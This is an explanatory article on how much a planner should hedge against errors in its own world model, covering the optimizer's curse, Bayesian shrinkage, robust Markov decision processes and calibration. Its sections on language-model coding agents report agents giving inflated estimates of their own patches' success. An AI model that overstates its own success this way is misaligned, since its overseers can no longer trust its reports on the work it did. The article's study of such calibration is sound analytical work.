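# How much a planner should hedge against errors in its own model

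## Why a planner should doubt its own success estimates

A planner is a system or person that chooses actions by predicting their results with a model of the world. Examples include a delivery robot that works out a path before it moves, a language-model agent that lists steps before it edits a program, and an analyst who compares two policies in a spreadsheet. If the model is wrong, the planner can choose a bad action that its calculations rate as good. It can guard against this by giving up some predicted performance for safety, but it has to decide how much to give up.

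A planner's success estimate is the probability it gives a plan of achieving its aim, or the expected value it assigns to the plan. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) define a version of this for coding agents. Their P(IS), "probability that I succeed", is the probability that an agent running on a given base model completes a given task, conditional on the information available when the estimate is requested. They collected these estimates on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that usually span several files. After reading a finished patch, agents running on GPT-5.2 Codex gave it a 73% chance of working on average, but only 35% of the patches worked. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and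 methods, 62% of the estimates on failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those on successful tasks were below 0.3.

Asking a planner for its estimate before it starts work doesn't remove the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate on 1,140 Python tasks, although most could predict which tasks they would solve at better than chance. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter agent in a simulated household succeeded in about 20% of its episodes. In one probe, with the agent always choosing its most probable output, it gave a confidence of exactly 0.50 at the first step of all 64 tasks, so its estimate carried no information about the task. These are all language models, and a robot's path planner may well err in other ways, but a success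 estimate needs an outside check.

### From a model to a value

The standard formal setting for planning over several steps is the Markov decision process. In the form that Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, uses, it consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a), a reward function R(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ that reduces the weight of later rewards. The transition function is the transition model: it gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. A policy π assigns an action to each state. The value of a policy at state s is the total discounted reward to expect from there on, and it satisfies

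V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. In words, the value is the reward now plus the average value of wherever the action leads. To plan is to look for the policy with the highest value.

All of this takes T as known. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) calls that requirement often prohibitive in practice, because a system that learns from data has only estimates of the probabilities. The same is true of the "world models" of recent AI research, which in the narrow sense are a learned transition function and a reward predictor. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges, because the planner feeds each prediction into the next. Rigter adds that even small errors in the model can produce large errors in the solution.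 When a planner treats the single best-fitting model as true, that model is called the nominal model.

### Ignorance and chance

Someone who starts taking the bus to work in a new town doesn't know how often it runs late. After a year she knows that it is late about one morning in five, but she still can't say whether it will be late tomorrow. She has lost most of her epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true model and can be reduced with more data. Her remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from chance in the world itself. Most planners face both kinds. In a Markov decision process, the transition probabilities express the aleatoric uncertainty, and the epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about those probabilities (*Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, 2023).

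Whether an uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatory depends on the modeller. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. If the commuter gets an app with live bus positions, she can look up part of what she had put down to chance. Machine-learning researchers took up the distinction partly because of safety requirements, according to *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019). *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) objects that the field has since attached several different mathematical quantities to each word, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to report "the epistemic uncertainty" as one number. Here, the rougher test of whether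 more trips would change the estimate is enough.

### A courier robot with two routes

A courier robot can take a short route, worth 10 per trip, or a long route, worth 8. A crash on the short route subtracts 1,000, and we assume the long route has no crashes. None of the 1,000 recorded trips on the short route ended in a crash.

As a Markov decision process this needs three states: at the depot, delivered, crashed. The robot earns 10 for setting out on the short route, lands in the crashed state with probability p, and loses 1,000 there. With no discounting (γ = 1), the value equation reduces to

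V(short) = 10 − 1,000p and V(long) = 8.

The two are equal when 1,000p = 2, so the break-even crash probability is 0.002, one crash in 500 trips. Below that the short route is better, above it the long one. (If a crash also cost the robot its 10, the break-even point would move to 2/1,010, or about 0.00198, which changes nothing of interest.)

The best-fitting crash rate for a record of no crashes is zero. Under the nominal model, the robot therefore estimates its chance of a crash-free trip as 1, values the short route at the full 10, and takes it. That may be the right choice, but it was made without comparing the crash risk with the break-even rate of 0.002. The nominal rate would be zero after either 10 or 100,000 clean trips, and the size of the crash penalty doesn't affect the decision because it is multiplied by zero. Yet a route with a true crash rate of 0.002 would still give 1,000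 clean trips about 13.5% of the time.

To bring the question back in, the planner needs a posterior, which is the probability distribution over possible models after the data have been taken into account. For the courier this is just a distribution over p. With it one can say exactly what caution costs. The hedge is the expected value, averaged over the posterior, that a planner gives up to protect itself against model error:

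hedge = (posterior average value of the best action) − (posterior average value of the chosen action).

Hedging is also called conservatism or pessimism. Suppose the posterior mean of p is 0.001. The short route is then worth 9 on average, and a robot that takes the long route, worth 8, gives up 1 per trip as a hedge. If the mean is 0.003 instead, the short route is worth 7, so the long route is the better choice and the hedge is zero. Both robots take the long route, so an auditor has to look at the posterior to tell which one is giving up expected value.

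### Why a single decision needs only the mean

For a single trip, a planner that maximises expected value should not be more careful just because it is less sure of the crash rate, p. The value of the short route is linear in p, so its average over the posterior is 10 − 1,000 × (the mean of p), which does not depend on the posterior's spread.

At one depot, the settled depot, the engineers have so much data from identical routes that they can put the crash rate at exactly 0.001. At another, the drain-cover depot, the engineers have already counted the clean trips and assign a 60% probability to the route having no hazard and a 40% probability to a loose drain cover giving it a crash rate of 0.0025. The mean crash rate there is 0.4 × 0.0025, which is also 0.001. The short route is therefore worth 9 at both depots, and both robots should take it. The uncertainty about the drain cover is no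 reason for extra caution.

The general rule, from Howard's *Uncertainty about Probability* (1988), is that logical consistency requires using the mean of an uncertain probability for a single occurrence and for any decision made without further information. Howard warns against using the median instead. At the drain-cover depot, the median crash rate is zero, so a planner that used it would repeat the nominal model's mistake.

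The mean is also a more cautious estimate than people may realize. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook on uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment, the numerical modelling of how a plant can fail. It repeats an observation from a 1997 commission paper that the mean in typical assessments of this sort lies at about the 70th to 80th percentile of the distribution, because a long tail of high failure rates pulls it up. Anyone who adds a margin to the mean is therefore starting from a figure well above the median.

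Imagine one urn with equal numbers of black and white balls, and another with black and white balls in an unknown mix. Keynes wrote in 1921 that the probability of drawing white is 1/2 for either urn, but that the argument for this figure has greater weight for the known one. *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) follows the case through Ellsberg's 1961 work and treats it as a challenge to the Bayesian idea that a single number per event can represent rational belief. A planner that maximises expected value is indifferent between the urns. Many people feel that it shouldn't be, but whether they are right is disputed, and the arithmetic above can't settle it.

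Howard's condition about further information matters because the spread of the posterior, though irrelevant to the next trip, can affect which route the robot should take on the one after it. Suppose each robot crashes on its next trip. At the settled depot, the crash rate is still 0.001 and the short route is still worth 9. At the other depot, the crash proves that the drain cover is loose. The rate there is now 0.0025 and the short route is worth 7.5, so the robot should switch to the long one. In Howard's own numerical example, the failure of one nuclear plant in a group with a low failure probability can significantly raise the probability that an analyst must assign to a second failure.

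### Long plans and shared unknowns

The averages stop being so simple once a plan uses the same unknown rate more than once. Consider a plan of ten steps, all of which must succeed. Each step succeeds with the same probability q, and the planner knows only that q lies somewhere between 0.9 and 1.0, with every value in that range equally likely. Plugging in the mean rate of 0.95 gives

0.95¹⁰ = 0.599.

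Averaging the plan's success over all possible values of q gives

(1 / 0.1) × ∫ q¹⁰ dq from 0.9 to 1.0 = 10 × (1 − 0.9¹¹) / 11 = 0.624.

Uncertainty about q makes the averaged figure higher than the plug-in figure, because q¹⁰ curves upwards. The plan always works if q is 1.0, and it works with probability 0.349 if q is 0.9. The midpoint of those two probabilities is 0.674, while the middle rate of 0.95 gives 0.599. The averaged and plug-in figures are equal for a one-step plan, but for fifty steps they are 0.195 and 0.077. The gap also depends on the steps sharing one unknown rate. If each of the ten steps had its own independent rate from the same range, the averaged figure would fall back to 0.599.

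Ignoring its own uncertainty can make a planner too cautious. Suppose the ten-step plan yields a reward of 10 if it succeeds, and the alternative yields a certain 6.1. A planner using the plug-in estimate values the plan at 5.99 and rejects it, while one that averages over the posterior values it at 6.24 and accepts it.

With backups, the effect goes the other way. Drouin and colleagues describe a system with two parallel valves that fails only if both valves fail to open. The mean failure probability of a valve is 1.5 × 10⁻³, so treating the two as independent gives a system failure probability of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. But the analysts' knowledge of both valves comes from the same data, so one unknown rate governs both, and the average of its square is 6.0 × 10⁻⁶. Ignoring this understates the system's mean failure probability by a factor of 2.7. The average of a power exceeds the power of the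 average, which raises the probability that all ten steps succeed in the earlier example and the probability that both valves fail in this one.

The effect occurs in every value a learned planner computes. For a fixed policy, the value is V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy. *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that, because the inverse contains every power of P, the estimated value is generally biased even when the estimates of the transition probabilities are not. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents an approximation by Mannor and colleagues for the size of this bias and for the variance, which can be used to build a confidence interval around the value. All this holds for a single policy fixed in advance, and picking the best-looking of many plans adds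 a separate upward bias.

Shared unknowns also make losses more likely to cluster. Suppose each depot sends 1,000 robots down its short route on the same morning, too close together to learn from one another. Each depot should expect one crash, but the chance of three or more is about 0.08 at the settled depot and 0.18 at the drain-cover depot. If the firm can pay for two crashes and a third would bankrupt it, the drain-cover depot is the greater risk, despite having the same expected number of crashes.

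The case for going by the posterior average thus depends on the payoff being linear, and it also takes the posterior as given. On the second point, Bickford Smith and colleagues write that Bayesian optimality "says nothing at all about how well our beliefs match reality". A hedge might still be right for several reasons. The estimates that go into the posterior may be biased upwards, as the coding agents' were. The planner or its auditor may distrust the prior, which strongly influences the posterior when the records show no crashes. A loss may be irreversible, or hit the whole fleet at once, and so do more harm than a linear payoff reflects. And the failure that matters may be absent from the records, and the model's builder may never have thought of it, in which case averaging over p will not include it.

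## Correcting success estimates before adding caution

A planner whose success estimates tend to be too high should correct them before adding any safety margin. The right correction depends on the source of the error, and one source affects even a planner whose individual estimates are all unbiased.

### The optimizer's curse

The errors in an unbiased estimate average out to zero. Suppose a planner makes such an estimate for each of several plans and picks the plan with the highest estimate. A plan is more likely to be picked if its estimate is too high, so the picked plan's estimate is too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

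Their simplest example has three options, each worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a planner that trusts it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten, according to the pages reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019).

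The proof doesn't need the errors to be normal. Write V for the estimates and μ for the true values. Let k be the plan with the highest estimate and m the plan that is truly best. Then

V_k − μ_k ≥ V_m − μ_k ≥ V_m − μ_m.

The first inequality holds because k has the highest estimate, and the second because m has the highest true value. The estimate for m is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero, and the disappointment on the left therefore averages zero or more.

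Now take a planner with 20 plans, each with a true success probability of 0.70, and an error of 0.05 in each estimate. The highest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the best estimate averages

0.70 + 1.87 × 0.05 = 0.79.

If the planner generated 1,000 plans of the same quality, the highest success estimate would average about 0.86.

Crash records can mislead the courier robot in the same way. Suppose its depot has 20 possible short routes, each with 1,000 recorded trips and a true crash rate of 0.002, the break-even rate. Each route has a 13.5% chance of having no recorded crashes, but there is a 94.5% chance that at least one of the 20 has none. The nominal model values a route with no recorded crashes at 10, so the robot takes it, even though its true value is 8, the same as every other short route.

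Equal plans are the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. If the three plans are worth −1, 0 and 1, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time and its average disappointment falls to 0.54. With gaps of 2 between the plans, the disappointment is 0.21, and with gaps of 3 it is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The original article reported 0.22, 0.05 and 0.00 because of a simulation error, which made disappointment seem to shrink much faster than it does.

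Errors that all the plans share don't contribute to the curse. If a robot's map overstates its battery life, every plan looks better by a similar amount and the ranking barely changes. In the 20-plan case, if half of the error variance were common to all the plans, the highest estimate would average 0.77 instead of 0.79. The shared error still needs a different check, such as comparing past predictions with outcomes.

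### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, which is a distribution over the plan's true value before the estimate comes in. For normal errors the calculation is short. Let the true value μ have a prior with mean m and standard deviation τ, and let the estimate V equal μ plus an error with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of μ is proportional to

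exp[ −(μ − m)² / 2τ² − (V − μ)² / 2σ² ].

This is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak, where the slope of the exponent is zero:

(V − μ) / σ² = (μ − m) / τ².

Solving for μ gives the corrected estimate:

corrected estimate = w·V + (1 − w)·m, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The formula shrinks the estimate towards the prior mean. It shrinks it more when the estimate is noisy (large σ) or when plans of this kind differ little (small τ). In the original 20-plan case the plans don't differ at all, so τ and w are zero and every estimate shrinks to 0.70.

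Suppose instead that the plans' true success probabilities vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the error's. Then w is one half. The estimates spread out more than before, and the highest of 20 averages 0.83. Shrinkage halves its distance from 0.70, giving 0.77, which is the chosen plan's average success rate. Picking the highest estimate was still a good idea, since a random plan would succeed only 70% of the time, but the planner was wrong to expect 83%. Gelman (2026) stresses in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is about over-optimism and that the choice itself may be fine.

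Shrinkage removes the bias by replacing each plan's raw estimate with its posterior mean, which is the average true value given the estimates. The planner needs this average because it knows the estimates but not the true values. The raw estimates were unbiased only in the sense that they were right on average for a fixed true value. Since the posterior mean already takes the estimates into account, using them to pick a plan can't introduce a new error. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the proof and also shows that, if the prior is right, ranking plans by posterior mean does at least as well on average as ranking them by raw estimate.

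When all the plans have the same prior and the same error, shrinkage doesn't change their order. It can do so when some estimates are noisier than others. Keep the prior at 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and compare two plans:

| Plan | Raw estimate | Error (σ) | Weight (w) | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Correcting the figures moves plan B ahead of plan A. The order changes because the correction gives a better estimate of the mean, not because it adds caution about an uncertain plan. Using a different prior for each plan can also change the order, for instance if A belongs to a type of plan that has usually done badly.

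### Where the prior comes from

The Bayesian remedy requires values for m, τ and σ. Ben-Haim objects that the planner may have no source for the distributions they describe. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a post by a former analyst at GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, goes further. It argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when the uncertainty is large and poorly understood. In the discussion below the post, the analyst adds that in many situations any particular prior is very hard to defend.

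The objection has some merit, because a wrong prior gives a wrong correction. In the example where the best estimate is 0.83 and the true average is 0.77, a planner that set τ to 0.15 instead of 0.05 would correct the estimate only to 0.82. If it set τ to 0.02, it would correct the estimate to 0.72, which is too low.

But a planner can't avoid the problem by refusing to choose a prior. If it uses its raw estimates, it behaves as if τ were infinite and w were 1, which we already know is biased. Other selection rules are subject to versions of the curse too. If a planner picks the plan that looks good under the largest number of models, that number will be too high on average, as one commenter on the GiveWell analyst's post points out.

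The planner can often estimate the prior from its own data. The variance of the estimates across plans is roughly τ² + σ², so the planner can subtract the known error variance, σ², to find τ². If 20 estimates with an error of 0.05 have a standard deviation of about 0.07, then τ is about 0.05. If their standard deviation is only 0.05, the apparent differences between the plans are probably all noise. At the depot with 20 short routes, the 20,000 recorded trips should include about 40 crashes, which puts the average crash rate near 0.002. If the counts vary no more than they would by chance, the planner has no reason to rate the route with the clean record as safer than the others.

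Companies that run thousands of online experiments have the same problem, because the experiments that lead to a launch are the ones with the best-looking results. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, concede that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so after selection. Their method estimates the prior from the data and then adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment. In a later version, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that the method had less bias and better interval coverage than existing methods in simulations and on data from Meta, where they work, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. This is good evidence for planners that make many similar choices, but it doesn't help much with a one-off plan with no comparable predecessors, where the GiveWell analyst's objection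 still stands.

With enough data, a planner can correct its estimate without a prior. It chooses a plan using one half of the data and estimates that plan's value from the other half. Luck in the first half doesn't affect the second, so the new estimate is unbiased. But the planner chooses less well because it has less data to choose with. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the best correction depends on whether it matters more to have an unbiased estimate of the chosen plan's value or to choose well.

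### Searching a learned model

Splitting the data this way works only if the second half supplies real outcomes for the chosen plan. Often the planner has no such outcomes and evaluates the plan with a model instead. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) tests this kind of evaluation in a simulation of placing refugees in cities, built so that no placement policy could beat random assignment. A standard method of choosing and evaluating a policy with a model still estimated employment gains of about 60%. Published studies that evaluate real refugee placement in the same way report gains of 22% to 75%.

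In Bastani and colleagues' analysis, training a second model on separate data did not solve the problem. Two models of the same type can share an error, for example because both are too simple or because the training method biases both towards the same answer. Good accuracy on held-out data doesn't rule this out, because the new policy takes actions that were rare in the old data, where the models' errors may be larger. Of the 55 papers on data-driven decisions that Bastani and colleagues found in the journal *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their policies with a model, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the policy. Where the old decisions were randomized, Bastani and colleagues prefer to check the new policy only on cases where it agrees with the action actually taken, with weights based on how likely that action was. This method uses real outcomes, but its estimates become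 very noisy when there are many possible actions.

A planner that learns values step by step is subject to the optimizer's curse at every update. Q-learning, a common method in reinforcement learning, estimates the value of an action as its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates biases the result upward, and the update passes the excess back to earlier states. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates from different data, using one to choose the next action and the other to estimate its value.

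Besides picking among random errors, search can steer plans toward errors that raise their scores. A planner that follows the slope of the model's score follows the combined slope of the plan's true value and the model's error. Once there is little true value left to gain, most of the remaining improvement in the score may come from the error. *CriticJEPA* (2026) tested this in a simulated maze by running the planner from 720 saved states for 0, 10, 30 or 90 rounds of optimization, then executing the resulting actions. The extra rounds mainly improved the model's score and did little for the executed outcome.

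More planning can make results worse. In *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, Chen (2026) gave a planner 4, 8 or 12 rounds of optimization at one decision in a block-pushing task and kept everything else the same. The planner succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 trials respectively. In one trial, four rounds produced a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7, which worked, while eight rounds produced a plan with a better predicted cost of 10.3, which failed. Both of the lost successes came from the same one of eight scenes, so the experiment gives almost no evidence of how often extra planning hurts.

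Other results from 2026 support the opposite conclusion. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), wider search and frequent replanning both raised success with the same imperfect score. On the block-pushing task, a single plan chosen from 9,000 action sequences succeeded 67.4% of the time, against 36.1% for a planner that replanned as it went but tried only 1,920 sequences in total. In a maze, the replanning version did better, with 89.6% against 77.1%. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a learned planner improved for up to eight rounds of refinement, and further rounds made no noticeable difference. *IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, and the planner barely improved. At least some failures therefore come from poor search, which correcting for model error would not fix.

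An auditor can separate the two kinds of failure with a test that *Search or Scoring?* (2026) credits to research on machine translation. Take a plan that is known to work and score it with the planner's model. If it scores better than the plan the planner chose, the search failed to find it. If it scores worse, the model is at fault. It also helps to run the planner with several search budgets and record predicted and actual results for each. If the prediction keeps rising while the result stays flat, the growing gap is bias that the planner should remove from its estimate, and it has no reason to search further. (Disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, can give an earlier warning.)

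### Language-model agents

Selection among plans can't explain all the overconfidence researchers have measured. In the February 2026 study by Kaddour and colleagues, agents overestimated their chances of success before any code existed. The table gives average estimates at three points, with the first and last calculated from the reported overestimates.

| Base model | Patches that worked | Estimate before the work | Estimate after reading the patch | Estimate after looking for bugs |
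|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

For the last column, the researchers told the reviewing agent to find flaws in the patch before giving a probability. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working, but the fix failed. The bug-finding reviewer had given it 25% after noticing that a later function would still leave out the new field.

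The evidence is mixed on whether looking for bugs helps agents tell good patches from bad ones, though examples like this suggest it does. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the prompt lowered estimates by about 0.12 on failed patches and 0.11 on successful ones, so it did not help the agent distinguish them. With the other two models, the drop was larger on failed patches, but the difference was not statistically significant. The bug-finding review also cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

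If all the estimates are too high by a similar amount, there is a cheaper fix. Platt scaling takes past estimates and their outcomes and fits a curve that turns a raw score s into a corrected probability:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b)).

Platt scaling fits a and b to the data. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it cut the calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates) from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-finding prompt cut it only to 0.30. The 0.01 probably understates the error on new tasks, since the paper doesn't mention testing the curve on tasks other than those used to fit it.

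Recalibration also can't add information, since it keeps the tasks in the same order as long as a is positive. For a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed patch, the GPT-5.2 Codex reviewer gave the successful one the higher estimate only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With such a weak signal, the corrected estimates must mostly lie close to the overall success rate of 35%, which is shrinkage again with the success rate as the prior mean. The correction is enough to stop someone from accepting every patch because of a 73% estimate, but it doesn't help them choose which patches to accept.

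All of this assumes that the benchmark marked the patches correctly. OpenAI reportedly estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark in this study, are broken. If 30 of the 100 sampled tasks were broken and each caused a working patch to be recorded as a failure, the true success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the 73%, 77% and 61% that the agents predicted. The remaining gap for Claude Opus 4.5 would be four points, well within the sampling error for 100 tasks.

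If the grader had wrongly failed thirty patches, the ordinary reviews would still look overconfident, but the bug-finding estimates for GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, at 61% and 47%, would be too low. Platt scaling would do worse, because it would have fitted its curve to wrongly graded outcomes and would lower the estimates for GPT-5.2 Codex to 35% when the true rate was 65%. Thirty such errors is an extreme assumption, but anyone who recalibrates a planner should check the grader first.

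An auditor should also allow for success estimates that are too low. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates partway through a task, the estimates tended to fall as the work went on, by about the same amount for tasks that would succeed as for tasks that would fail. Three quarters of the way through, the average estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. A standard deduction for overconfidence would have made that estimate less accurate.

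In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (December 2025) found nearly the opposite pattern on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. They asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models were no better than the others. The two studies used different models and benchmarks, and in the later one a separate agent made the estimates, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the opposite results. Some of the models date from 2024 and none came out after early 2026, so a newer model needs its own measurements.

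The same three authors also tested how overconfidence affects decisions. They offered each model a series of nine contracts, each to write a Python function, with $1 for success and a $1 penalty for failure. They ran 512 series and chose the tasks so that a model could do half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could do would average 50 cents per contract offered. After each accepted contract, they told the model whether it had succeeded, and they instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

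Every model kept predicting a success rate above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made a profit of about zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose, although its stated confidence fell much less and it got no better at distinguishing tasks it could do from those it couldn't. The main problem was the models' estimates. Given those estimates, all the models chose fairly rationally, and each came close to maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

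The paper concludes from these choices that the models are risk averse, since they turned down contracts that their stated probabilities made profitable. But the choices alone can't show whether the models prefer safety or are adjusting for known overconfidence. A model that accepts an even bet only when it states at least a 70% chance of success looks risk averse. However, if it succeeds on only half of the tasks to which it gives 70%, then 70% is the right threshold.

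### Counting the same doubt twice

A correction changes the planner's estimate of a plan's value. This isn't hedging, because the planner gives up no expected value by using a more accurate estimate. The planner hedges only when it passes over the plan that looks best after correction.

The difference matters because people often set safety margins to allow for biased estimates. Suppose the courier's engineers know that the nominal model overrates routes with clean records. They subtract 1.5 from the short route's nominal value of 10: 1 for crash risk that a clean record may not show, and 0.5 for their other worries. That leaves the short route at 8.5, above the long route's 8, so the robot takes the short route.

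Later the engineers replace the nominal model with a posterior whose mean crash rate is 0.001. The estimate for the short route drops to 9, which already accounts for the hidden crashes. If they forget to change the margin, the short route scores 7.5 and the robot takes the long one, giving up 1 per trip because the same doubt is counted in both the estimate and the margin. They should cut the margin to 0.5, which raises the short route's score to 8.5.

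Shrinkage can overlap with a margin in the same way. It has already lowered plan A's estimate from 0.80 to 0.72 because the estimate was noisy, so a further penalty for the noise would need a separate reason. If someone recalibrates the contract-taking model but keeps its 70% threshold, the model will turn down jobs that it has a real 60% chance of completing, even though each is worth 20 cents on average.

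## Representing what the model does not know

The courier's posterior had a mean crash rate of 0.001, but we have not yet explained where such a figure comes from. A planner can represent uncertainty about its model in several ways, and the choice determines which errors it can hedge against. If the representation leaves out the real danger, the planner's predictions will span a narrow range and give no sign of that danger.

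### Counting outcomes

When a planner can list the possible results of an action, it can count how often each has happened. The Dirichlet distribution turns those counts into a posterior. The planner gives each next state a starting pseudo-count α, which acts like observations made before the data came in, and adds the real count n. The posterior mean probability of state i is then

(α_i + n_i) / N, where N is the sum of α + n over all the next states.

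*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) uses a small example with three possible next states, observed 3, 2 and 5 times. Adding a pseudo-count of one to each gives totals of 4, 3 and 6, and mean probabilities of 0.31, 0.23 and 0.46. The standard deviation of a probability with mean m is √(m(1 − m)/(N + 1)), where N is the sum of the totals, here 13. For the third state it is 0.13. With 1,000 observations in the same proportions, it would fall to about 0.016.

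The courier's short route has two outcomes, crashed and delivered. Starting from one pseudo-count each, 1,000 clean trips give totals of 1 and 1,001, so the mean crash rate is 1/1,002, or about 0.001. The posterior also gives a 13.5% probability that the crash rate is above the break-even rate of 0.002. (It matches the earlier 13.5%, the chance of a clean record at that rate, because this prior is flat.)

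Starting from half a pseudo-count each would halve the mean crash rate to 0.0005. A flat prior can badly distort the estimates when there are many states. If an action has 1,000 possible next states and has led to the same one ten times out of ten, one pseudo-count per state gives that state a probability of only 11/1,010, or 1.1%. Pseudo-counts of 0.001 would give it 91%.

The method assumes that the list of outcomes is complete and that the chance of each is the same on every trip. If thieves start stealing robots and "stolen" isn't on the list, its estimated probability stays at zero however many robots disappear. In its usual form, the method also learns about each state and action separately, so a crash on one route doesn't change the estimate for an identical route next to it.

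### Disagreement within an ensemble

Counting doesn't work for a robot whose state is a camera image, because it will hardly ever see exactly the same image twice. Such a robot usually learns its transition model with a neural network, and a common way to measure the network's uncertainty is to train several copies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formulas. If M models make predictions f₁ to f_M for the same state and action, the prediction is their mean and the uncertainty is their average squared distance from it:

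μ = (1/M) Σ f_m and u = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m − μ‖².

If three models predict that a robot will stop after 2.0, 2.1 and 2.5 metres, the mean is 2.2 metres and the variance, u, is about 0.047. The models start from different random weights but learn from the same kind of data. Training leads them to similar predictions where data are plentiful, but their predictions tend to spread out where data are scarce because they depend more on the initial weights.

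But models of the same type can share an error, as Bastani and colleagues warned. If all three predict 2.2 metres and the robot slides 3 metres, u is zero even though the error is 0.8 metres. The size of u also has no fixed meaning as a probability, unlike the spread of a Dirichlet posterior.

Disagreement between models seems to track error less well as the planner strays further from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five separately trained copies of one world model. When the actions came from the policy for the task, the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678. With random actions it was 0.027, so disagreement was almost useless for identifying wrong predictions. This is a problem for planners, since a wide search tends to turn up unusual actions.

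*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from ten episodes with a learned model of a robot. Disagreement tracked error even among predictions from the same episode and the same number of steps ahead. About half of the overall relationship between the two came from differences between episodes, because some episodes had both larger errors and more disagreement. That half would be of little use for choosing between plans within an episode.

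### Sets of possible models

An uncertainty set contains the models that the planner treats as possible, without assigning them probabilities. The simplest kind gives a range for each transition probability, such as 0.1 to 0.9. Machine-learning researchers working on classification use a similar set, called a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) builds one from a lower and an upper probability for each class.

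Another approach starts with a few complete models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stock-control problem with one model each for low, normal and peak demand. The set of possible models contains every mixture of the three. This keeps the set small even when the state is continuous, but it leaves out any demand pattern outside those mixtures, such as a month with no orders.

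Most methods also assume that the set is rectangular, which Suilen and colleagues define as having no constraints linking the probabilities at different states or state-action pairs. This makes planning much easier, but it can admit implausible models. Suppose a drone uses 50 units of battery each way in still air, and an unknown wind adds up to 10 units in one direction and saves the same amount in the other. A round trip always takes 100 units. A rectangular set doesn't require the wind to be the same on both legs, so it allows a headwind both ways and a total of 120. A planner that guards against this worst case would reject the trip for a drone with 110 units, even though the drone could certainly complete it.

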